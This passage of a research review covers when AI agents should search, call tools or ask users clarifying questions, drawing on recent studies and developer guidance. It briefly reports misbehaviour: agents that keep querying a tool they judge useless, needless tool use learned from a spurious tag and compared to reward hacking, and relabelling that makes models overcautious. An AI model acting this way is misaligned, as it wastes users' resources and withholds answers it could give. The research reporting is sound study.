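Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the activations of the six open models, similar to Sun and colleagues' probes. One classifier predicts need, and another predicts utility, meaning whether a call will raise the score. On three sets of search questions, the need classifiers had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.88, averaging 0.68. The utility classifiers averaged 0.63. Need should be easier to predict because it depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with it. Both averages are far below what Sun and colleagues'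 probes achieved on artificial tasks.

Even so, the need classifier was useful. When it controlled Mistral's searches, the model searched on 73% of the subjects and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. With searches limited to 40% of questions, the classifier raised the six models' scores by an average of 0.03 over the baseline. That baseline was fairly easy to beat, however, because it kept each model's own search calls in order until the budget ran out.

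On hard arithmetic problems, the same approach lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier made Mistral use the calculator far more often, and Mistral uses it badly. A developer should therefore check that a tool helps a particular model before having the model use that tool whenever it struggles.

### Agents that keep using a useless source

Every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point an agent should stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop. Each question required two facts from a collection of ten paragraphs, and the agent had eight actions. In some runs the search tool was broken and returned paragraphs from other questions.

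After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect the agent's next action. The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But even after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions.

Stopping earlier would often have led to a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results on each of 284 questions, and at that point it chose to answer only one of those questions. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right from memory.

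Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. This suggests the agents didn't keep searching just because they expected the next search to work. The original instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions. When Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models about it, the models mostly answered on the last action, and when the researchers doubled the limit to sixteen, the models waited until the sixteenth. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked.

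A program that enforced the rule worked better. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the program removed every option except answering. Success with the broken tool rose for every model. Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that partly followed the evidence without help, went from 40% to 51%. The limit of five suited this experiment because sources that recovered did so after at most three failures. Real sources would need a different limit, and their failures are less obvious than the off-topic paragraphs returned here.

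### What sets off a search

Some commercial models search selectively. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested models from 2025 on 200 questions about news from after their training and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. It often said it lacked the information but didn't look for it.

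The two selective models were partly responding to how the questions were worded. Over half the news questions contained a date or a word such as "recent", but only one common-knowledge question did. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, the two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with such a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. An agent like this may look up the price of a seal only if asked for the "current" price.

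Models also differ in how often they call tools they don't need. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models some tasks that needed a tool and others that didn't. Most models didn't call tools when they weren't needed, but the Llama 3.1 models called them every time. Llama 3.1 70B and the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B differed by 89 percentage points on the tasks that needed no tool.

An unnecessary tool can do harm even if the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of a set of questions from their own knowledge, but only 63.5% when they also had a tool on a related subject that couldn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4% but called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so in most trials it neither answered the question nor used the tool.

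Details unrelated to what an agent knows can also affect whether it makes a needless check. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) had a DeepSeek model open a simulated door. A list in the prompt showed which key worked, and an optional inspection could only repeat that information. The model inspected the key first in 14 of 48 runs, but in none of 48 when a short exchange about penguins being birds came before the task. In another test, with two working keys, it inspected first in 9 of 12 runs when the inspection tool was listed first in the menu and in 1 of 12 when it was listed second. The door opened every time in both tests, so measuring only success would have missed these differences. The results come from one model in one artificial task.

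*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models with published measurements. It tests 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, on whether to consult an expert, a decision with the same form as whether to search. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and consulting the expert deducts points. As with the unreliable helper earlier, a model should consult only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the deduction. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert scores −0.5, which is worse than a wrong answer without help, so a model should never ask, regardless of its confidence. Yet 28 of the 46 models clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half.

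More detailed tests covered seven smaller open models. Four of them asked for help 12 to 14 percentage points more often when it carried a small fee than when it was free. The models could read and compare the numbers in the prompt, but when given the accuracies and the fee, they chose the better option only 59% to 69% of the time. These seven had to decide without writing out any reasoning, which probably made the task harder.

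You et al. then had a program apply this rule, which raised eight models' scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The program did equally well when it used a model's average accuracy on earlier questions instead of the model's confidence on each question. Knowing an agent's unaided success rate was therefore enough to correct most of the bad decisions here, even without a reliable confidence estimate for each question.

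### Should an agent use tools only when it must?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should use external tools only when "epistemically necessary", meaning when it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning about what it already has. They present this framework, which they call the Theory of Agent, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

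In this framework, a model's *internal task set* is the set of tasks it can complete reliably without outside help. Its *knowledge boundary* separates these from the tasks it could complete only with tools. The boundary differs between models, so no single policy for using tools suits them all.

An agent can't observe its boundary directly. It has to estimate *p*, its chance of completing the task without tools given what it has read so far, and compare this with a *solvability threshold* *α*:

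- if *p* ≥ *α*, continue reasoning
- if *p* < *α*, use a tool

The estimate changes during a task. An agent that has found the plant's file may be able to do the rest alone. Developers can also set *α* according to how much risk they accept and how much they care about efficiency.

Wang, Qian and colleagues claim that an agent that keeps using tools for tasks it could do itself will not get better at those tasks. This, more than saving money, is the reason for the rule. Most training rewards only the final result, so when a reliable tool is available, calling it is the safest way to earn the reward. The agent then rarely has to reason its way to an answer, and training has little good reasoning to reinforce and few mistakes to correct. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without learning what the developer wanted.

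Wang, Qian and colleagues contrast their view with three others. Treating an agent as a planner assumes it already knows enough to plan, and gives no rule for when to look for more information. Treating it as a learner that maximises reward lets it overuse tools as long as it succeeds. Treating it as the manager of a fixed workflow lets it finish the task without checking whether each step was justified. The objection to reward-maximisers applies only if the reward doesn't penalise tool calls. The researchers themselves recommend a penalty for each call, which discourages needless use.

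The rule can fail when a check is cheap. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that a pump takes a 40 mm seal. The wrong size would stop production and cost $1,000, while opening the pump's drawing costs ten cents. If the drawing is reliable, checking it saves an expected 0.02 × $1,000 = $20, so the agent should check, but under the rule with *α* = 0.95 it would not.

Wang, Qian and colleagues could reply that a developer who worries about stopped production should set a higher *α*. In this example, checking is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 0.9999. But that threshold, like the threshold for asking, depends on the costs of the check and of a mistake. If *α* has to change with both, "only when necessary" means little more than "only when worthwhile". They also say that minimising cost isn't what makes their rule right.

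Their caution makes more sense if agents handle the results of checks badly. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with tools that returned plausible but false results. The models adopted false web-search results 68% of the time, and such results often replaced correct answers the models had given without tools. Suppose the drawings are right only 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the agent's. An agent that always adopts what the drawing shows drops from 98% accuracy to 95%. When the two disagree, the agent's own belief is right about 71% of the time, so it should look for a third source instead of switching. Even an easy check is worth making only if the agent will weigh the result sensibly.

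**Stale facts** are a problem for the agent's estimate of what it knows more than for the rule. If a supplier has moved since the model's training, the agent can't give the right address from memory, so by definition a search is necessary. But the agent may feel sure of the old address. Qian and colleagues distinguish facts that change slowly, such as who runs a company, from those that change fast, such as the company's newest product. This distinction helps, but slow facts change too. If a fact has a 5% chance of changing each year and the training data is 18 months old, the agent should be at most about 93% sure of it, however clearly it remembers. *Position* doesn't discuss this case.

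*Position* also leaves out **users who want sources**. A manager may want a link to the data sheet before approving an order, even if the agent is certain of the material. The manager can't inspect the agent's confidence but can check the claim against a document. Finding a source could count as part of the task, which would make the search necessary, but a rule based on *p* alone would still miss this case because the reason to search is what the manager needs to see.

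The claim about stunted ability is an argument about training, and Wang, Qian and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. A model whose weights stay fixed after release loses no ability by searching. Even during training, the claim may be too strong, because practice on other tasks might carry over. A test would train two copies of a model, one with free use of tools and one with tools only for tasks it couldn't do without them, and then compare how well both perform without tools.

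Some abilities may also not be worth developing. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 correctly squared numbers averaging 22 digits 81% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with a free calculator. A purchasing agent that always has a calculator would gain little from getting better at squaring numbers without one.

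## When to ask the user

An agent that can't find a seal's price on one website can try another. But if the manager hasn't told anyone whether she cares more about price or delivery time, searching won't settle the question, though her past orders may contain clues. The agent can ask her, which takes some of her attention, or try something and let her correct it.

Suppose she writes, "Send me a table of the quotes." She wants it sorted either by price or by delivery time, and the agent thinks price is 60% likely. A table in the right order is worth 1 point to her, and one in the wrong order is worth 0.2. Reading and answering a question uses attention worth 0.1 points, and correcting the order uses 0.15.

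| What the agent does | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Sorts by price, with no chance of correction | (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.68 |
| Asks first | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Sorts by price and lets her correct it | (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.85) = 0.94 |

If she is about to take the table into a meeting, the agent should ask. If she is at her desk, it should send the table. When a correction fully repairs the result, trying first is better if:

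(chance of being wrong) × (burden of correcting) < (burden of asking)

Here the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.1. Asking would be better only if the agent were wrong more than two thirds of the time, which can't happen if it picks the likelier of two options.

This only works if the manager notices the mistake while she can still fix it. She will see at once that a table is in the wrong order, but if the agent wrongly assumed the plant could wait six weeks for seals, she may not find out until the production line stops.

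### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this choice into REVOIR, a procedure that runs on an ordinary language model without further training. At each turn:

1. The model lists some possible intentions behind the request and gives each a weight for how well it fits the conversation so far. It states these weights in words, because token probabilities also react to irrelevant things such as typos.
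2. It drafts possible actions and scores each one against every intention. The value of an action is the weighted average of its scores.
3. It drafts several questions. For each, it picks an intention at random in proportion to the weights, writes the answer that a user with that intention would give, revises the weights and finds the best action under the new ones. The value of the question is the average result, minus the burden of reading it and replying.
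4. If the user can correct mistakes, the model imagines her corrections to its planned action in the same way and adds what it would gain from a second attempt.
5. It asks the best question if that has a higher value than acting, and otherwise acts.

In the table example, the second step gives 0.68, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.94.

REVOIR's first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions. A second language model played the user, who had one of each question's several possible meanings in mind. Messages up to a set number of words carried no penalty. Beyond that limit, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 point, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. In the main comparison, the limits were 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user. A developer whose users hate long exchanges could lower these limits.

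When the agent's first answer was final, methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR did. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues then let the simulated user correct wrong answers. With a small Llama model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its total number of questions and corrections also fell, while that total rose for every other method they compared.

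The second test was a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The agent had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR met 58.8% of the preferences of users who appeared as examples in its prompt and 56.0% of the preferences of new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions met 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask as they went.

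The examples account for part of REVOIR's lead. Without them, REVOIR met 51.5% and 49.5% of preferences, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions. So most of the always-asking agent's questions added nothing, and knowing something about what other people like helped more than asking further questions. The penalty for each question in this test was only 0.0005, so REVOIR should have asked any question it expected to raise the share of preferences met by even 0.05 percentage points.

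Ordinary reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The extra reasoning apparently went into writing a better answer, but a model can't work out by reasoning how this manager wants her table sorted. The comparison somewhat favours REVOIR, because the other agents had no explicit way to weigh the burden of a question.

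REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. It also has not been tested on real users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is reasonable, but real people also ignore questions, misread them and change their minds.

### When the agent overrates its questions

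Dong and colleagues use the same basic rule, with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and a fixed penalty for each. They tested it on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the alternatives separately for each condition and did not tune their own method.

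The table gives Gemini's scores on a mixture of two games. In one, the agent has to identify one of 100 animals and gets 1 point for a correct answer. In the other, it has to identify which of 15 diseases a patient has and gets 10 points for a correct answer.

| Penalty per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
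| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

The best alternative changes from row to row, so a developer who set a fixed confidence threshold of 90% would have to change it whenever users became busier. In the last row, the agent did worse than one that asks nothing, probably because it overestimated the value of its questions. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average, because it can also choose to ask nothing. The agent's probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, although a right answer about a disease was worth ten times as much.

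### Ambiguous questions and clear ones

Training can also teach a model when to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present CIGAsk, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for asking about ambiguous requests and for asking questions whose answers help. They tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables. An ambiguous question might ask for a company's losses without specifying which of the table's two years. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. All five rows use the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

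| Method | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer at once | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt lets the model choose | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

When the prompt let the model decide whether to ask for clarification, the model asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Always asking gave the worst score, so a bad clarifying question can make the answer worse as well as annoy the user.

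The fine-tuned model was trained on conversations that included clarifying questions, but it never asked one, possibly because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If a model can't tell which questions are ambiguous and always takes its most probable action, it will answer every time.

CIGAsk is far more selective, but it would still bother users quite often. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, it asked for clarification with good reason on about 14% of all questions and needlessly on another 22%, so about three in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much attention each one takes and how bad a wrong figure would be.

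### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions between real users and its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got harder, the agent's own stops also increased faster than interruptions by users.

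Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent has more occasions to ask even if it can't judge which ones matter. Anthropic did not compare how often Claude asked with how often it would have failed without asking.

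A Claude model sorted samples of the stops and interruptions by their apparent reasons. The most common reasons for Claude to stop were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to get missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Most of these concern things only the user can supply, though the agent could perhaps have collected some of the test results itself. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In some of those cases, Claude probably should have asked first.

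Users also came to rely more on correction as they gained experience. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Relying on correction makes sense in programming, where a user can run the code and undo a change. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, in which case it is more useful for the agent to ask beforehand.

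Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, a Claude model classed only 0.8% as irreversible. A reversible action can still waste hours, but these figures suggest that an agent can often realistically act first and let the user correct it, and that it could ask before every irreversible step without asking very often.

### What developers tell their models

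The guidance in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is close to the value-of-information rule. The assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against "the inconvenience of asking the user". It should look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web, and ask only if it is still unsure. It should usually attempt the task and mention what would improve the result, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear.

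Some of the examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

- If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the assistant should ask about the tone and any shared memories, because a generic card is little use.
- If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to answer for another Rochester instead.
- If a developer wants a piece of code translated and nothing else in the reply, it should pick a likely setting for the code and state its choice in a comment.

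The second and third examples state an assumption the user can correct instead of asking a question. This takes less of the user's attention, and none if the assumption is right and the user skips it.

For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree beforehand on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a single list that includes the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections before booking anything. OpenAI also warns that too many requests for approval may "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Approval from a user who has stopped reading the requests provides no information, so each needless question also makes later ones less useful. None of the formulas above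 include this effect.

When an action would be hard to undo, the agent can sometimes choose a reversible one instead. In another example, an assistant asked to delete old promotional emails offers to archive them, so that the user can recover any it removes by mistake.

These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update to the document, on August 18, 2026, but the summary of changes doesn't mention clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target that current models don't fully meet.

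Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. But it advises against requiring a person to approve every action, because it expects this requirement to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

OpenAI also tells the assistant to avoid trivial questions by assuming that users have "goals and preferences similar to an average, reasonable human being". That works for colleges in Rochester, but not for a delivery limit that varies by plant. The agent has to notice that it is making an assumption before it can weigh the risk of being wrong against the burden of asking.

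### The case for human norms

A developer might reasonably prefer an agent that asks when a good employee would, even if the two know different things, because users already have expectations from working with people. A manager expects a buyer to check before spending an unusual amount, but not to ask what a pump seal is. If an agent follows the same customs, she can predict when it will ask her and plan her day accordingly.

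Those customs also involve a lot of tact. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, so "Which plant?" would count the same as "Is the delay because of your illness?" They acknowledge that questions can intrude on privacy and that modelling the mental effort of answering is still an open problem. People learn which questions are rude, which are better left until later, and which they should ask even when they are nearly sure, such as whether to wire $50,000 to a new supplier. Human conversations contain thousands of such judgements that no developer has thought to formalize.

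The agent's estimates of its own uncertainty may also be too poor to replace human habits. If its probabilities are wrong, an agent that calculates carefully from them can do worse than one that copies a sensible person. Dong and colleagues' agent asked questions that weren't worth the penalty for asking, and the model that Li and colleagues prompted asked more often when there was nothing to clarify.

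However, language models have not followed human norms closely. In 2024 Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared models' replies with people's in the same conversations. The models made fewer attempts to establish a shared understanding, for example by asking what the other person meant, and tended to assume it instead. Training on people's preferences between replies reduced these attempts further. In a later study of conversation logs, Shaikh and other colleagues found that models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification. Both studies used models that are now old, and Claude Code's frequent stops suggest that newer agents can behave differently.

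To match the human rate, those models would therefore have had to ask more questions, which might well have been an improvement. But that rate would still have been too low for them, because they lacked the shared history that lets people who work together ask so little.

Colleagues also expect each other to ask when they lack information, rather than at a particular rate. When the experienced buyer orders seals without asking, the manager can infer that she knows the delivery limit. The manager will infer the same about an agent that doesn't ask, and will be misled if the agent has copied her behavior without knowing the limit. To follow the human norm, the agent has to ask in cases where the buyer wouldn't, because she knows things it doesn't.

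A developer can use human conversations as a model for how to word questions, when to ask them, and what is too private or too risky, while setting how often the agent asks according to what it doesn't know. If the agent's confidence is unreliable, past corrections are a better guide. Suppose it has sent the manager 50 tables sorted by price, and she asked for a different order 20 times. Its chance of getting the order wrong is then about 40%, whatever its confidence. The record won't include mistakes she didn't notice, so it works better for tables than for delivery limits.

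For those, the agent can at least state its assumption. "I've assumed the plant can wait six weeks. Is that right?" takes the manager a few seconds to read and lets her check something the experienced buyer would have known. If the order can't be cancelled, the agent should wait for her reply before placing it, because she may be on a plane and not see the message in time.

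## Training agents to seek according to their own gaps

Several of the methods described so far leave the agent unchanged and use a separate program to decide when it should ask or search. A developer can also train the agent to make these decisions, but the training has to depend on what that particular agent can do without help. Ordinary demonstrations don't take this into account.

### Demonstrations relabelled for the student

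A developer can test the agent before writing the demonstrations. Suppose she has records of what 1,000 old pump seals were made of. She has the agent name each seal's material ten times without tools. If it is usually right about a seal, she writes a demonstration that gives the material at once, and if it is usually wrong, she writes one that opens the pump's drawing first. Training on these demonstrations is still imitation, but they now include searches for the seals this agent usually gets wrong.

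*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) did this with expressions of doubt. The model answers each training question once, and is then trained on the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if it was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Average precision, like AUROC, is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam questions, a 13-billion-parameter model had an average precision of 68.9 after this training and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller models gained less, and one did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning when tested on unfamiliar subjects.

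A variant sorts the questions by how much the model's answers vary, without checking whether they are right. The model answers each question ten times, and developers add "I am unsure" after the correct answer for the half of the questions with the most varied answers. This variant generally scored higher than the original, but it trains the model to express doubt on half of the training questions, whether it knows the answers to 30% of them or 80%.

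Relabelling can make a model too cautious. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that training a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong lowered its accuracy on one set of trivia questions from 45% to 29%. They give two reasons. Questions that look alike to the model can get opposite labels, so it learns to decline both. The labels also describe the model as it was before training, so they become outdated as it learns. In *R-Tuning*, for instance, a model can learn the right answer from an example that also trains it to doubt that answer.

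To see how much a model changes, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on only the questions it already answered best, then tested it on the rest. The probability it assigned to the right answer rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. Even a rise from 10% to 12% counts, so many of the "I don't know" labels on those questions would still have been correct. They propose doing this trial fine-tuning first and dropping the "I don't know" examples on which the copy improved. A developer who keeps training the agent would need to repeat the test.

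Demonstrations from a stronger model can also teach a student model to use tools in ways that don't work for the student. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with tools that could read text, find objects, count them or enlarge part of the picture. Most of the 4,057 demonstrations came from questions the model had failed before training, and a smaller number showed direct answers to questions it had got right. A strong model proposed the tool calls. After each call, eight models, some of them about the student's size, tried to answer the question using what the tool had returned. The method dropped a sequence of calls if the eight models' answers got worse or if two calls in a row didn't help.

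For comparison, Mao and colleagues trained another copy on the strong model's own demonstrations, with the same questions and tools. On a test that involves finding small details in large photographs, the results were:

- 77.5% before training
- 59.7% after copying the strong model
- 77.0% after training on the selected demonstrations

In this and two similar tests, the student that copied the strong model enlarged part of the picture on 54% to 74% of questions, compared with 35% to 41% for the other student. The strong model entered the coordinates of the area to enlarge. The student that copied it did the same, but its visual perception was too weak to get the coordinates right. The other student often used the object-finding tool to locate the area first.

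On that test, training on the selected demonstrations neither harmed nor improved the model. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 85.9%. It also raised the score of the model trained to imitate the strong model to 83.8%, making up for most of the harm from the bad imitation.

### Imitating only where imitation can work

Weihs and colleagues, who proved the policy-averaging result, leave the demonstrations alone and change how much the student learns from each one. Their method, ADVISOR, combines two penalties:

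penalty = *w* × (imitation penalty) + (1 − *w*) × (reinforcement-learning penalty)

*w* = e^(−*αd*)

To calculate *w*, they train a second imitator alongside the student. It sees only what the student sees and learns only by imitation. The distance *d* is how far this imitator's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and *α* sets how fast *w* falls as *d* grows. Weihs and colleagues measure *d* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With that measure, if the teacher is certain to take a particular action, the formula reduces to *w* = *q*^*α*, where *q* is the imitator's probability for that action.

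When the employee enters the plant's address, which the agent can also see, the imitator might predict it with 98% probability. With *α* = 4, *w* is then 0.92, and the agent mostly copies her. When she picks between two suppliers according to a delivery limit the agent can't see, the imitator can predict her choice with 50% probability at best. With the same *α*, *w* is then 0.06, and the agent learns almost entirely from the results of its own choices. If it sometimes asks for the limit and this leads to better orders, it will ask more often.

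The method also did well in simulated worlds other than Poisoned Doors. In the maze below, the teacher acted at random whenever the student got close to the goal.

| Task | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | Other combinations | ADVISOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross a maze with lava (reward, maximum 1) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Reach a given point in a building | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
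| Find a given kind of object | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

In the last task, reinforcement learning alone finished slightly ahead, but after a tenth of the training ADVISOR had twice its success rate.

ADVISOR helps prevent silent guesses but not needless questions. The buyer in her first week asks for the limit on every order, so the imitator predicts her perfectly, *w* is 1, and the agent copies every question. The method can also miss a valuable question when an informed teacher's actions are nearly predictable. If 95% of plants can wait, the employee orders from the cheapest supplier 95% of the time, and *w* on those orders is 0.81. The agent therefore mostly copies her, although asking is worth $50 under the earlier payoffs. Weihs and colleagues leave language tasks to future work.

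### A price on seeking

Reinforcement learning scores the agent's own attempts, so the score reflects its current abilities. But according to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the best search agents mostly train on a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. An agent that searches nine times for an answer it could have given without searching still gets 1. If it reports that it found too little information, it gets 0, the same as for a wrong guess.

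Many of these systems use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model attempts each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If eight attempts are all right and four of them included a search, none scores above average, so training does not discourage the searching.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, showed how an agent can learn to search needlessly. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which tend to need a search, and 500 maths problems, which don't. Every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index. On new school maths problems, the trained agent searched 0.9% of the time without the tag and 40.1% of the time with it. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so rewarding right answers would hardly have discouraged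 the needless searches. The training in this experiment couldn't have corrected them anyway, because none of its maths problems had the tag.

The mix of training questions can also affect how often an agent searches. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) attributes a higher search rate in one run to a training set with relatively few questions that the model could answer without searching.

Rewarding only right answers can also eliminate tool use. In one of Mao and colleagues' runs, tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time alone and 85% of the time when a tool call works. If half its calls fail, and it is right only 20% of the time after a failed call, then it is right 52.5% of the time overall when it calls the tool. Training therefore removes the calls before the agent learns to write them properly. By contrast, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026)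 reports that reinforcement learning increased tool use in a model that had already learned from demonstrations how to call tools. Its calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy on number puzzles improved.

In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) also found that a small model avoided tools when it was rewarded only for its answers. They added a reward for using the same set of tools as a much larger teacher, in any order. A 1.7-billion-parameter student then averaged 40.9% on maths tests, compared with 38.6% when trained with the answer reward alone. Encouraging a weak student to copy its teacher's tool use can therefore help, but this student loses the extra reward whenever it uses a tool that the teacher didn't need.

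The obvious way to discourage needless searches is to subtract a fixed amount for each one. Suppose half an agent's questions are easy and half are hard:

- On easy questions, it is right 90% of the time alone and 95% with a search.
- On hard questions, it is right 20% of the time alone and 60% with a search.

| Policy | Score if a search deducts 0.1 | Score if a search deducts 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
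| Never search | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always search | 0.675 | 0.475 |
| Search only on hard questions | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The third policy is best under either search penalty, but an agent that can't tell hard questions from easy ones can't follow it. That agent learns to search every time under the lower penalty and never under the higher one, so raising the penalty replaces over-seeking with under-seeking.

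An agent with some sense of what it knows can learn when to search from just a reward for correct answers and a penalty for each search. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) train a model this way in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, and report that its searches match the gaps in its knowledge without anyone having to map those gaps beforehand. When no search engine is available, a developer can treat the model's attempt to search as a sign that it lacks the answer.

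Some developers penalize only the calls beyond a budget. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows one and a half times as many calls as a reference solution uses, so if the reference uses four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. This avoids penalizing most necessary calls, but it also lets the agent make a few needless ones without penalty. The budget is also based on the reference solution rather than on what this agent needs.

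Yang and colleagues instead subtract 0.5 for each call that a judge model considers unnecessary. This almost eliminated the searches triggered by the tag. But the judge decides whether "a competent model" could answer without the tool, so an agent that is bad at arithmetic may lose points for using a calculator it needs.

Mao and colleagues measure the need on the student itself. Before reinforcement learning, the student attempts each question 16 times without tools. If it is right at most eight times, it makes eight more attempts with tools available. A right answer that used a tool then earns a bonus during training:

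- 0.5 if at least two of the eight attempts were right with a tool and at most one was right without
- 0.2 if exactly one was right with a tool
- nothing on questions that the student usually answered correctly without tools

A version that gave a bonus of 0.2 on every question did worse on all nine tests, by up to 18 points. It also made more pointless calls, such as displaying the same image again.

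The rule can still reward tool use that lowers accuracy. A student might be right on 8 of 16 attempts without tools, then use a tool on all eight later attempts and be right on only two. The tool has halved its accuracy, but the question gets the largest bonus. The bonuses also become outdated, because Mao and colleagues measure the need for tools only once. If the student later learns to answer a question with this bonus every time without help, it earns 1 for a right answer without a tool and 1.5 for one with a tool. It would earn more on average by using the tool if the tool gave the right answer more than two thirds of the time.

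### Rewards that depend on confidence

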